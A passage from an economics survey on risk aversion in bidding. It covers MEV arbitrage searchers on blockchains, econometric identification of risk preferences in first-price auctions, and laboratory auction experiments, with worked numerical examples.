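The amount searchers pay for failed transactions varies greatly between blockchains. *When Priority Fails* (2025) finds that on Arbitrum, Base and three similar networks, the share of transactions that reverted rose from 5% to 10–20% after an upgrade in March 2024 made transactions much cheaper. Arbitrage bots on these networks rarely used priority fees, and on Arbitrum they competed mainly on speed. When bots do attach a priority fee to a failed attempt, it can be tiny. *To Wait or To Probe* (2026) measures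 an average of about a millionth of an ether, less than a cent, for the type of bot that paid the most. On Base, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) attributes most failed transactions not to arbitrage but to bots that try to buy new tokens the moment they are listed.

### Being left with half a trade

He, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges*, study inventory risk. Two searchers see the same price gap. Each first trades on the centralised exchange, which fixes her profit if she wins, and then submits the opposite trade to the pool with a fee and a size of her choosing. The prize's worth is therefore certain, and the risk lies in coming second. He and colleagues compare three rules for the searcher who does:

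- Under the no-revert rule, her trade goes through at the worse price that her rival left behind.
- Under the auto-revert rule, her trade fails. She pays part of her fee and bears a cost for the unwanted position, which grows with its size.
- Under the selectable-revert rule, she chooses between these two in advance. This is the closest to practice.

As in the all-pay example, no symmetric equilibrium with fixed bids exists, so searchers choose their fees at random. When trades do not revert, a searcher usually trades less than she would if she were sure of being first, and low fees are more likely than high ones. She can also make a profit on average if the gap and the pool are large enough.

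When trades revert automatically and unwanted positions cost nothing, a searcher trades the full amount and makes no profit on average, and high fees are at least as likely as low ones. Suppose the trade earns $12 before transaction fees, the base fee is $5.60 and a failed transaction costs 20% of its fee. The highest possible fee is then about ten times as likely as the lowest, and each searcher trades with a probability of 85%. Zhu and colleagues' formula gives the same probability, because the two models are the same without inventory risk.

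The cost of an unwanted position reverses these patterns. When it is large, searchers trade less than the full amount and choose low fees more often than high ones, even if trades revert automatically. When reverting is optional, they stop using it as this cost rises. At intermediate costs, they combine high fees with reverting and low fees with not reverting, because a searcher whose trade will revert gets nothing from coming second.

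Revert protection is therefore not always a benefit in this model. When unwanted positions are costly, searchers trade less and leave more price gaps open with automatic reverting than they do when every trade goes through. Waiving the fee for a failed transaction does not undo a sale of ether that the searcher has already made.

He and colleagues test the model on 100,000 trades between ether and a dollar-linked token in a Uniswap V2 pool, from 27 October to 1 December 2024, using Binance's price for each second. Of the 249,642 blocks, 8,377 contained a profitable price gap. Of these, 6,640 had no trade that looked like arbitrage, 1,725 had one, and 12 had two. Fees rose with the size of the gap and of the pool, as the model predicts, and trades were larger when gaps and fees were larger.

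They infer from three patterns that searchers are averse to inventory risk. In the 12 blocks with two trades, at least one searcher had not made her trade conditional on being first. About 89% of the arbitrage trades were smaller than the most profitable size. Priority fees were more often low than high. In their model, none of these patterns would occur if unwanted positions cost nothing.

### Other explanations for the same patterns

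The trade sizes are weak evidence, because He and colleagues calculate the most profitable size at the second when the gap was widest. A risk-neutral searcher who chose her trade at any other moment would appear to be holding back. If the gap beyond the pool's fee was 0.10% at its widest but 0.07% when she chose, her best trade would be 30% smaller than the calculated one. The calculation also leaves out Binance's trading fee, which even at its lowest rate, 0.01725%, would make the best trade for a typical gap 17% smaller.

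The pattern of fees is weak evidence about searchers' caution because it combines opportunities of very different sizes. The model predicts which fees are most common for a given opportunity, not across all of them. He et al. report the gaps in their data at ten evenly spaced percentiles. With a pool of median size and a base fee of $5.60, the largest priority fee that a searcher could pay without a loss is below $10 at six of these percentiles, between $10 and $20 at two, about $21 at one and about $48 at the last. Low fees would therefore be the most common even if every searcher bid the maximum. The data also cover only fees charged on computation, so they omit direct payments to builders.

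The 12 blocks with two trades may suggest the opposite. If each of two searchers had traded at random with the same probability in every block, and neither had ever let her trade revert, about 100 blocks should have had two trades, given that 79% of the blocks with a gap had no arbitrage trade. The number should have been even higher if large gaps attracted both searchers. The actual number suggests that losing trades usually failed or that builders dropped them, which in the model is a sign of low inventory costs. Some of the 24 trades in these 12 blocks may not have been arbitrage, since 11 of them would have lost money.

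A searcher can have an inventory cost without being risk-averse. The model requires only that the cost rise with the size of the position, possibly linearly. The fee for buying back the ether on Binance would meet this condition, and even a risk-neutral searcher would count it.

He and colleagues do not estimate the cost, but the one they use in an illustration is too large to explain easily by risk aversion. They set it, in dollars, at 0.32 times the square of the amount of ether. If ether costs $3,000, the best trade for a small gap in a pool of median size is about 5.8 ether, worth $17,000, and being left with it would cost $11. If ether's volatility is 70% a year, the standard deviation of the change in this position's value over 12 seconds is about $7.50. By the mean-variance formula, a risk premium of $11 would require a ρ of about 0.4 per dollar. A trader with that ρ would barely accept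 an even chance of winning $2.60 or losing $1.30. The cost would make more sense if she expected to hold the position for hours, but she could sell it on Binance within seconds.

Finally, searchers may not trade in the order that He and colleagues assume. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, assume that searchers wait for the pool trade to go through before they trade on the centralised exchange, to avoid inventory risk. The researchers cannot see the exchange trade, so they use markouts, which value each pool trade at the Binance price a fixed time later. For 19 of the 23 largest searchers, the median profit peaked and then fell, and the researchers take the peak as the moment when the searcher started to sell. For the two largest, it came 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the block's scheduled time. If this is right, a failed pool trade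 leaves the searcher with no position, and the remaining risk is that the prize's value changes over a second or two.

These markouts may be better evidence on inventory risk than trade size. Searchers who traded illiquid tokens appeared to sell at once, even though their own selling moved the price against them. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for closing positions quickly. But a risk-neutral searcher would also sell quickly if she expected the price gap to close. For four of the 23 searchers, profit stayed flat for at least ten seconds, which suggests they kept their positions.

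### Faster execution and random delays

A shorter wait between blocks reduces the risk from a failed trade, because prices have less time to move before the searcher can try again. The standard deviation of a price change is about 3.5 times smaller over one second than over 12 seconds. *Second Thoughts* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect on arbitrage between Binance and Uniswap, using prices from July to September 2025. The simulated trader submits both trades at once, and the pool trade succeeds with a fixed probability of 35%. If it fails, she bears inventory risk and can close her position on Binance, try the pool again or wait.

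The trader takes an opportunity only if its average profit minus λ times its standard deviation is at least zero, with λ = 0.01. This deduction grows in proportion to the spread of outcomes, like the deduction for loss aversion in Balzer and Rosato's model, so it still matters when the stakes are small. An average profit of $5 with a standard deviation of $20 would be worth $4.80 to her. She completes 535% more trades with one-second execution than with 12-second execution, and her trading volume is 203% higher.

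Adadurov and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower variance of profits, but most of it does not depend on risk aversion. A simpler trader, who takes every opportunity and ignores risk, completes 371% more trades, largely because she gets more chances to trade. In a pool with a 0.05% fee, the increase is 313% for the simple trader and 500% for the risk-averse one. The risk-averse trader's increase in that pool never falls below 416% when λ varies between 0 and 0.03, so more than half of the difference between the two traders remains when λ is zero. That part must come from how the risk-averse trader selects opportunities and handles failures. The simulation also assumes that transactions cost nothing and that faster execution attracts no new rivals, who would make each success less likely.

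Bergault, Hafsi and Sánchez-Betancourt (2026), in *Trading in CEXs and DEXs with Priority Fees and Stochastic Delays*, model a trader whose pool order is certain to go through, but after a random delay. She can pay a higher priority fee to shorten the average delay. The delays follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so halving the average delay also halves its standard deviation. The best fee depends on her current holdings, the price gap and the time left to trade. They find that choosing the fee this way earns considerably more than using fees without a strategy, and that a few fee levels are enough to get most of the gain. The model takes the delay for each fee as given, so it describes one trader's best response to latency risk and not an auction.

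### What searchers keep

Wu and colleagues provide the best measurements of what searchers earn. They estimate that 19 searchers made $233.8 million from 7.2 million arbitrage trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025, after trading fees and base fees but before payments to builders. Those payments, which include priority fees and direct transfers, total about $144 million across the individual searchers, or 61% of the $233.8 million. The next table shows some of these searchers. Apart from Wintermute and SCP, the names are labels Wu and colleagues assigned to anonymous addresses.

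| Searcher | Relation to builders | Revenue, $ million | Share paid to builders | Median margin kept per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Owns one | 71.4 | 66% | 21% |
| SCP | Owns one | 71.1 | 81% | 19% |
| Kayle | Favours one | 28.3 | 57% | 28% |
| Shen | Uses several | 18.1 | 35% | 53% |
| Karma | Uses several | 3.0 | 17% | 71% |

Much of the difference in margins has nothing to do with risk. When SCP pays beaverbuild, a builder under the same ownership, the money stays within one business and helps the builder win the auction for the next block. Another searcher, Graves, sent all its trades to a single builder and paid it more than the trades earned. Private refunds might explain this, but Wu and colleagues could not observe them. The margins are also upper estimates, because the calculation assumes that each searcher sells at the most profitable moment and does not move the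 price by selling.

Risk aversion is unlikely to explain why searchers kept 39%, although this is close to the 36% in the example where losers pay in full. The median trade of the three largest searchers earned between $6 and $11. If the prize in the example is worth $10, a risk aversion coefficient of ρ = 2 means 0.2 per dollar, which is far too cautious for a firm that makes thousands of trades a day. These searchers also submit their trades privately, and many builders protect private trades from fees for failure. Without those fees, the example would predict a margin of 10% to 15%, even with this extreme risk aversion.

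Competition is a more likely explanation than risk aversion for the differences in searchers' margins. The largest searchers mostly trade the main tokens, where they typically earn less than 0.1% of the amount traded. Smaller searchers earn 0.2% to 1.2% on less popular tokens, which are more volatile and attract fewer rivals. A risk-averse searcher would demand a larger margin on such tokens, but a risk-neutral one with few rivals could also keep more of the profit.

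## Why can risk aversion not be read from bids alone, and what would reveal it?

An economist who wants to measure a risk discount can see the bids, but not what the bidders thought the prize was worth or how much they disliked risk, both of which affect every bid. If two different combinations of values and preferences would produce exactly the same bids, economists say that the bids do not identify the preferences. The economist then needs a different kind of information to tell the combinations apart, because more bids won't help.

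### From bids to values

Early studies mostly assumed a particular formula for the distribution of bidders' values and chose the version that best fitted the bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary if bidders are risk-neutral and have independent private values. Each bidder chooses her best reply to her rivals' bids, which the economist can also observe.

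Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and let g be its density. A bidder with value v raises her bid until the extra cost, G(b) per dollar, equals the gain from winning more often, g(b) · (v − b), so

v = b + G(b)/g(b).

The economist can estimate everything on the right side of the equation. Suppose a bid of 0.40 wins 60% of the time and a bid of 0.41 would win 61.5% of the time. Then G/g is 0.6/1.5, or 0.40, and the bidder's value must be 0.80. Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, show that when values are independent, the economist needs only the winning bids and the number of bidders. The probability that all n bids are below b is the probability that one bid is below b, raised to the power n, so the economist can calculate the second probability from the first.

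For a risk-averse bidder, u/u′ takes the place of the profit v − b. If λ(m) stands for u(m)/u′(m), where m is her profit, the formula becomes

v = b + λ⁻¹(G(b)/g(b)).

Since λ(m) is larger than m for any risk-averse bidder, the same bids imply smaller profits and lower values than under risk neutrality. The formula now has two unknowns, the value and the function λ, but the bids give only one equation.

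Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and their utility is the square root of their profit, which is CRRA utility with c = 0.5. Each bids two-thirds of her value, so the bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.667. Two risk-neutral bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 4/3 each bid half their value, which produces the same distribution of bids. A bid of 0.40 comes from a value of 0.60 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. An economist who saw only the bids could not tell which kind of bidder she was observing, however many auctions she studied.

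The same bids fit more than these two cases. With CRRA utility over profit, λ(m) is m/(1 − c), and the bids fit any c from 0 to just below 1, with a highest value of 0.667 × (2 − c). *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2009) proves more generally that bids alone do not identify the model with risk-averse bidders, and shows that the model places only weak restrictions on the bids. Risk neutrality can be tested, because the values implied by the formula must then rise with the bids. If they don't, an economist can usually remove the contradiction by assuming more risk aversion, because the implied values approach the bids themselves as c approaches 1, and the bids rise by definition.

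### Variation in the number of bidders

The two explanations give different predictions when a third bidder joins. The table shows the highest bid that each kind of bidder would make.

| Number of bidders | Square-root utility, values up to 1 | Risk-neutral, values up to 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

Risk-averse bidders already bid close to their values to insure against losing, so extra competition raises their bids less than it raises those of risk-neutral bidders. Guerre and colleagues show in their 2009 paper that the way bids change with the number of bidders identifies the whole utility function, without assuming a formula for it, if the distribution of values does not depend on the number of bidders.

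The argument compares bidders of the same rank. A bidder with the highest value has the same value whether there are two or three bidders, so any increase in her bid when there are three reduces her profit by the same amount. For the highest bid, G/g is 0.667 with two bidders and 0.40 with three. The bid is 0.133 higher with three, so the profit at a G/g of 0.667 must be 0.133 larger than the profit at 0.40. For a risk-neutral bidder, the two profits would differ by 0.267, the same as the difference in G/g.

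The economist then finds the bidder in the two-bidder auctions whose G/g is 0.40. She is at the 60th percentile, and her bid rises by 0.08 when a third bidder joins. The next step leads to the 36th percentile, where the bid rises by 0.048, and the rises keep shrinking towards zero. All the rises add up to 0.333, which is the profit of the bidder whose G/g is 0.667, and exactly half that ratio. Repeating this from other starting points gives λ for every profit level in the data, and λ gives the utility function up to its scale.

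Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders reveals risk aversion only if the number of bidders is unrelated to the value of the prize. If the prizes in the three-bidder auctions were worth 11% more, the square-root bidders' highest bid would be 0.89 and they would look risk-neutral. If those prizes were worth 10% less, risk-neutral bidders would bid at most 0.80 and look risk-averse. Such differences can arise because better prizes attract more bidders. In the offshore oil lease sales studied in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003), the average winning bid was $0.6 million when none of the 12 largest bidders was interested in the area and $13.1 million when all of them were, a difference too large to come from competition alone.

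Guerre and colleagues therefore extend their 2009 result to cases where another factor changes how many bidders take part without affecting their values. In construction auctions, that factor might be the number of firms based near the site, provided that it doesn't also affect their costs.

### A formula for utility

Assuming a formula such as CRRA reduces the unknown function to a single number, c, but the example shows that bids alone still do not reveal c. One more fact, such as an appraisal showing that the highest possible value was 1, would be enough for an economist to conclude that c was 0.5.

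*Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (Aryal, Charankevich and colleagues, 2022) combines CRRA utility with variation in who bids. It allows each type of bidder to have its own CRRA parameter c and its own distribution of private costs. When two types compete, both types' bids must imply the same lowest cost, which gives one equation in the two values of c. If three types meet in all three pairings, there are three equations for the three values of c.

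In 411 Russian government purchases of printing paper in 2014, the supplier that bid most often made the lowest bids. Estimates from a model with risk aversion imply that it was the least risk-averse. Its risk-aversion parameter c is about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for occasional bidders and 0.9 for those that bid only once. It bid less because its costs were lower, though its bids alone might suggest that it was the most risk-averse. An analysis of the same data that treats every supplier as risk-neutral recommends a maximum price that should cut the government's costs by 14.0%, but the model with risk aversion predicts that this price would raise them by 15.2%.

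The estimates of c are hard to believe as measures of risk aversion. A supplier with c = 0.9 would give up a 50% chance of a $1,000 profit for a sure profit of about $1. Government units had to use this kind of auction for contracts worth less than 500,000 roubles, roughly $13,000, and few firms could survive if they were that cautious over sums of that size. A high c may instead reflect other things that pushed bids close to costs, such as suppliers expecting more rivals than actually appeared.

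### Two auction formats

If a seller uses both English and first-price auctions for similar goods, the English auctions can reveal bidders' values, because a bidder with a private value stays in until the price reaches it, however risk-averse she is. In the example, sealed bids bring in 0.444 on average from either kind of bidder, but English auctions would bring in 0.333 from the square-root bidders and 0.444 from the risk-neutral ones. Jingfeng Lu and Isabelle Perrigne used this approach in 2008.

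The comparison requires the seller to choose the format without regard to the quality of the goods or the likely bidders, and bidders to compete honestly in both formats. Bidders can collude more easily in an English auction, where they can see and punish anyone who breaks an agreement. Collusion there would lower English prices relative to sealed-bid prices, and so would risk aversion, by raising sealed bids. Athey and Haile describe preliminary estimates that bidding in English auctions of timber from several US national forests was less aggressive than competition would imply. Common values would bias the comparison in the other direction, because English auctions then earn more from risk-neutral bidders.

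### Entry decisions and reserve prices

In an English auction with private values, firms' decisions to take part reveal their attitudes to risk, but prices do not. Suppose each of two firms can pay 0.30 to inspect a prize and learn its private value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before the cost of inspection, a firm makes 0.50 on average if it is the only bidder, because it pays nothing for the prize, and 0.167 on average if both take part. Risk-neutral firms take part with probability 0.60, which makes this profit 0.30 on average, equal to the cost of inspection. CARA firms with ρ = 1 take part with probability 0.46, and the average profit is 0.346. The extra 0.046 is the risk premium they require to take part.

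*Inference of Bidders Risk Attitudes in Ascending Auctions with Endogenous Entry* turns this idea into formal tests. If the economist knows the cost of entry, she can estimate the average profit from prices and test whether it exceeds that cost. If she doesn't, she can test how the probability of entry changes with the number of potential rivals and the characteristics of the auction, because risk aversion affects this relationship too. The tests need firms to enter freely, because if some barrier keeps firms out, the remaining ones earn more than their entry costs even if they are risk-neutral.

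Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma (2026) apply a similar method to sellers in *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions*. They show that the best reserve price falls as the seller becomes more risk-averse, because a high reserve risks leaving the prize unsold. They can therefore estimate the seller's risk aversion from data on winning bids, reserves and the worth of the prize. In foreclosure sales of property in São Paulo, lenders and the court set lower reserves than a risk-neutral model predicts. Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma mention that unsold homes bring taxes, insurance bills and security costs, which would lead even a risk-neutral seller to set a lower reserve unless the measure of the property's worth already allows for them.

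### Why common values make it harder

With common values, the risk-neutral formula gives a bidder's tie value (the prize's average worth if her strongest rival has the same signal), not her signal or her forecast. Laffont and Vuong (1996), in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data*, showed that the bids in any such auction could equally have come from bidders with private values. Athey and Haile give a short proof. If each bidder's signal is replaced with a private value equal to her tie value, every bidder's best bid stays the same.

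Gimenes and Guerre (2019), in *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates*, warn that the imaginary private-value auction can give the wrong revenue for an English auction, where bidders would learn from each other, and probably the wrong reserve price.

One test for common values checks whether tie values fall as the number of bidders rises, since beating more rivals suggests that the prize is worth less. With private values, they would stay the same. But risk aversion also makes the values implied by the risk-neutral formula fall. For the square-root bidder with a value of 1, the formula gives 1.33 with two bidders and 1.20 with three, so an economist who assumed risk neutrality would wrongly conclude that the prize had a common value.

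The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the bidders are all risk-neutral and the prize is worth the average of their signals, each of which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The next table compares their highest bids with those of risk-averse bidders whose private values lie between 0 and 0.625.

| Number of bidders | Risk-neutral, common value | c = 0.75, private values |
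|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.588 |

With only two-bidder and three-bidder auctions, the two explanations fit every bid equally well, so an economist who assumed private values would find strong risk aversion where there was none. With four bidders, the explanations imply different bids, but the difference is less than 3%, and a slight difference in prize quality could hide it. With five bidders, the highest common-value bid falls, which cannot happen with independent private values. Hendricks and colleagues note that it can happen with affiliated private values, so falling bids do not prove that values are common.

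Gimenes and Guerre propose using bidder characteristics such as distance from a building site or experience with similar goods. If values are private, a rival's distance affects how she bids but not how much the contract is worth to anyone else. If values are common, it also affects what others learn about the contract's value by beating her. They prove that enough variation of this kind identifies how each bidder's valuation depends on the others' signals, but they assume bidders are risk-neutral.

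When the prize carries pure ex post risk, CARA bidders subtract the same risk premium π however many rivals they have, so their bids look just like bids for a prize worth π less. Variation in the number of bidders can therefore reveal ρ, through the insurance effect, but not π. To find π, the economist also needs to know how uncertain the prize's worth was.

### Learning what the prize was worth

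An economist can measure the worth of some prizes after the sale. She can then estimate the tie value directly by averaging the worth of prizes for which a bidder and her strongest rival both bid about b. If bidders are risk-neutral, this average should equal b + G(b)/g(b).

In the two-bidder auction for a prize worth x₁ + x₂ + noise, this comparison measures the risk premium exactly. A CARA bidder with signal x bids x − (ρ/2)s, and G/g is x, so the formula gives 2x − (ρ/2)s. The realised worth averages 2x, so the difference is the risk premium, (ρ/2)s. The economist can estimate the variance s from the spread of the realised worth and then solve for ρ.

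In other cases, the insurance effect works against the premium. In the earlier private-value example with ρ = 2 and a noise variance of 0.10, the bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.481, and G/g for her bid is 0.657. The formula gives 1.137, although the prize is worth 1 on average, so this risk-averse bidder appears to have overestimated the prize. She would appear to underestimate it only if the noise variance were above 0.237.

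Hendricks and colleagues applied the comparison to oil and gas leases off Texas and Louisiana sold between 1954 and 1970. They calculated each tract's value from production records up to 1991, using prices on the date of the lease sale, subtracting royalties and drilling costs, and discounting at 5% a year. They valued undrilled tracts at zero. Where more than six large bidders were interested in the area, the two estimates of the tie value agreed for most bids between $500,000 and $10 million. Where there were six or fewer, the formula gave more than the tracts turned out to be worth, except at bids near $1 million or below. The data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignored what winning implied about a tract's value.

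Hendricks and colleagues attribute the gap on the less competitive tracts to companies overestimating the tracts' worth. Companies bidding more to insure against losing would produce a gap in the same direction, and this effect is strongest when there are few rivals. Their model assumes risk neutrality, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

The method also depends on measuring the tracts' worth correctly. If oil companies' true cost of capital was 8% rather than 5%, the calculated values of production far in the future are too high, and risk-neutral bids look as if they contain a risk discount. Companies may also have produced more oil after 1973 because prices had risen, which would make the tracts look more valuable than bidders had reason to expect. Chance also makes the average worth imprecise. Tracts were worth $10.5 million on average in 1982 dollars, but the standard deviation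 was $41 million, so even with 1,260 tracts the standard error of that average is more than $1 million. The true error is larger because neighbouring tracts share geology. The average winning bid was $6.2 million, so a risk discount of 10% or 20% could easily go unnoticed.

### Other explanations for a discount

Uncertainty about which forecast to believe can look like risk aversion. An ambiguity-averse bidder considers several probability distributions reasonable and acts on the most pessimistic one. If she is pessimistic about the prize, she bids less, as though she were subtracting a risk premium. A trading firm that could not decide whether the next minute would bring an average profit of 5 or 15 might bid as if the average were 5, even if the firm were risk-neutral.

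A bidder who is pessimistic about her chance of winning bids more. Suppose two risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 1 each believe that a rival's value is below x with probability x², when the true probability is x. Each bids two-thirds of her value. With three such bidders, each bids 0.8 of her value, and for every number of bidders the bids match those of the square-root bidders. Aryal and Kim (2014), in *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models*, prove more generally that variation in the number of bidders does not separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary risk aversion. They separate the two by assuming CRRA utility and limiting how pessimistic bidders can be about the weakest rivals, which rules out the belief in this example. The bids of those with the lowest values then depend on c alone. In their simulations, ignoring ambiguity when it was present made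 the errors in the estimated distribution of values between four and twenty times larger.

Risk-neutral bidders can also look risk-averse when auctions differ in ways that they can see but the economist cannot. Suppose risk-neutral bidders have private values between 0 and 1, but in half the auctions the prize is worth 1 more to everybody. The highest bid is 1.50 with two bidders and 1.67 with three. An economist who pools the auctions sees bids spread over a wide range, so she underestimates how likely rivals are to be close behind the highest bids. She therefore overestimates G/g for those bids and calculates from them that c is 0.5. The lower half of the bids would give her the correct value, 0. She might notice this inconsistency and realize that something was wrong, but smoother differences between auctions would be harder to detect.

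One remedy is to use several bids from each auction. Any hidden difference between auctions affects all the bids for the same prize, so comparing those bids helps to separate it from differences between bidders. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* shows that several bids per auction, together with variation in the number of bidders, identify risk aversion even when auctions differ in ways the economist cannot see. Aryal and colleagues also allowed for hidden differences in the Russian paper contracts and found none, probably because supplying paper is a routine job.

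Weak competition lowers bids regardless of bidders' attitudes to risk. If three companies bid for a prize but two secretly cooperate, there are only two competitors. Risk-neutral bidders with values up to 1 would then bid at most 0.50, while an economist who counted three competitors would expect a maximum of 0.67. Competitors are hard to count even without collusion. Oil companies knew who had commissioned surveys of an area but not who would bid for a particular tract, and when all 12 of the largest bidders were interested, a tract attracted only about four bids.

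Finally, bidders may have costs that the economist leaves out. Hendricks and colleagues estimate that studying a tract cost each company several hundred thousand dollars. Part of the profit on the tracts a company won had to cover this expense, so that part was not a reward for bearing risk. Road builders with limited equipment may bid cautiously because winning one contract means giving up the chance of a better one. Mireia Jofre-Bonet and Martin Pesendorfer estimated in 2003 that this explained half the gap between bids and costs in highway auctions. Costs that rise with uncertainty are especially misleading. A trading firm that pays more to hedge in volatile markets would bid less for volatile minutes even if it were risk-neutral, so lower bids when the forecast variance rises would not prove that it disliked risk.

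### Ranges instead of single estimates

An economist can avoid choosing one assumption about what bidders knew by using the method of Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2017), which finds all the distributions of values that could explain a set of bids under at least one such assumption. The method works for both private and common values.

For two identical risk-neutral bidders and a common-value prize, a simple version of the reasoning bounds the prize's average worth. Suppose the highest bid anyone makes is 1 and the winning bid averages 0.667, as in the two-bidder auction without noise. Bidders do not lose money on average, so the prize must be worth at least 0.667 on average. Either bidder could also win every time by bidding slightly more than 1. Since neither does, bidding that much must earn no more than her actual average profit, which is half the difference between the prize's average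 worth and 0.667. The prize can therefore be worth at most 1.333 on average.

If the prize's realised worth averaged more than 1.333, the bids would be inconsistent with risk neutrality and full competition, whatever the bidders knew. But this test is weak, because it would detect a risk premium only if the premium were more than a third of the prize's average worth. The prize in this auction is worth 1 on average, and a risk premium lowers every bid, and therefore the upper limit of 1.333, by the amount of the premium.

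## Do bidders in laboratory auctions pay less for riskier prizes?

In a laboratory auction, experimenters decide what the prize is worth. They might tell a participant that it is worth $8 to her and pay her $2 if she wins with a bid of $6. They can also make the prize a gamble and choose how risky it is, whereas an economist studying real auctions has to infer both the value and the risk. But experimenters cannot choose how participants feel about risk, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether risk aversion explains bidding in these experiments.

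### Overbidding when the value is certain

In the 1980s James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker ran many first-price auctions in which each participant knew her own value and the range from which the computer drew everyone else's. With four bidders and values between $0 and $10, a risk-neutral bidder should bid three-quarters of her value. Winning bids were consistently higher than risk neutrality predicts, and some people regularly bid more than others with the same value. The researchers' main explanation, set out most fully in 1988, was that bidders have CRRA utility with different degrees of risk aversion.

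Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that experimenters should judge bids by the expected profit bidders give up, not by how far the bids are from the prediction. Suppose a bidder in the four-person auction has a value of $5 and her rivals bid as if risk-neutral. Her best bid, $3.75, earns her 15.6 cents on average. A bid of $4.25 earns 13.6 cents, so overbidding by 50 cents costs her only 2 cents. Harrison concluded that such evidence was too weak to reject risk neutrality.

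Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that Harrison had used median bids, which rarely win and therefore cost little, while their own early tests used winning bids. In one session with five bidders and 20 auctions, the participants earned $42.30 in total, but would have earned $119.28 if they had all bid as risk-neutral bidders do. This comparison exaggerates each person's incentive to bid that way, because most of the gain would have come from rivals bidding less. If everyone bid the same fraction of her value, a participant who alone switched to the risk-neutral bid would have gained about 23 cents per auction, compared with 77 cents if all five had switched.

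Changing the stakes is a better test of Harrison's objection. If people overbid because mistakes cost them little, larger payoffs should bring their bids closer to the risk-neutral level. Cox and colleagues report that tripling the payoffs had no significant effect. In later experiments, multiplying them by up to 20 moved bids slightly further from the risk-neutral level, but not significantly.

Other experiments count against risk aversion as an explanation for overbidding. Some paid winners in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so anyone who maximises expected utility should have tried to win as many tickets as possible on average, however risk-averse she was. Half of one group of inexperienced participants bid close to the risk-neutral level under this method, more than twice the share with cash payments, but most of them did not keep doing so when they returned for another session. Cox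 and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to evaluate gambles whose prizes are further gambles. Their critics John Kagel and Alvin Roth took the results as evidence against the risk-aversion explanation. Kirchkamp and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overbid when the winner paid the third-highest bid, a rule under which risk aversion should lower bids.

A bidder who underestimates her chance of winning can look risk-averse. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022) separated this explanation from risk aversion by having people bid against a computer and varying the computer's maximum bid. They found evidence for both, along with many bids that neither could explain.

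### Changing the risk

Kirchkamp and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how much risk the bidders faced. Their 214 participants in Magdeburg bid in pairs, with private values between 50 and 100. Each participant chose a bid for every possible value, and the computer applied these choices to 50 auctions, of which 1, 10 or all 50 counted towards the participant's pay. Bids for a prize worth 100 fell when more auctions counted, because good and bad results averaged out. The next table also gives the average bids for other values.

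| Value | Risk-neutral bid | 1 auction counts | 10 count | 50 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47.8 | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| 60 | 55 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| 80 | 65 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 75 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

Increasing the number of auctions from 1 to 50 reduced the average squared distance from the risk-neutral bids by 45.5%. The lower risk is the likely cause. Participants with 50 auctions also saw 50 results per round, which might have taught them to bid better, but an extra group that saw only one result per round was not significantly further from the risk-neutral bids than the group that saw 50 results and was paid for one.

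Risk aversion does not explain the rest of the pattern. Participants still overbid for valuable prizes when they were paid for all 50 auctions, which left little risk. At the lowest values, people bid less than the risk-neutral amount, and reducing the risk made them bid even less. One reason may be that a bidder with a value of 50 can hardly make a profit, so she loses little by bidding very low. Kirchkamp and colleagues suggest that if some bidders are not fully rational, rational rivals may do best by bidding low when their values are low.

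### Recovering values that the experimenter already knows

Laboratory data can also test economists' methods for estimating bidders' values from their bids. Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, used an experiment in which 18 MBA students in Houston bid for prizes worth between $0 and $30. Before each auction, each student chose one bid to use if there were three bidders and another if there were six. Bajari and Hortaçsu estimated the values from the bids alone and compared their estimates with the real values.

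On average, the students bid about 81% of their value with three bidders and 87% with six, while risk-neutral bidders would bid 67% and 83%. A formula that assumes risk neutrality therefore overestimates values in the three-bidder auctions. For example, a student with a value of $30 would bid about $24.40, and the formula would give a value of about $37. With six bidders, where overbidding was smaller, the formula recovered the distribution of values fairly well.

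Allowing for risk aversion helped Bajari and Hortaçsu estimate bidders' values only when they already knew roughly how risk-averse people were. Their estimates of the risk-aversion parameter c from the bids were all above 1 for two of the three sessions, although comparing the bids with the known values gave figures mostly around 0.5 for three bidders. When they set c to 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments, the estimated values were close to the real ones. But a single c does not fit both the three-bidder and six-bidder auctions, since the same students' average bids imply a c of about 0.55 with three bidders and 0.25 with six.

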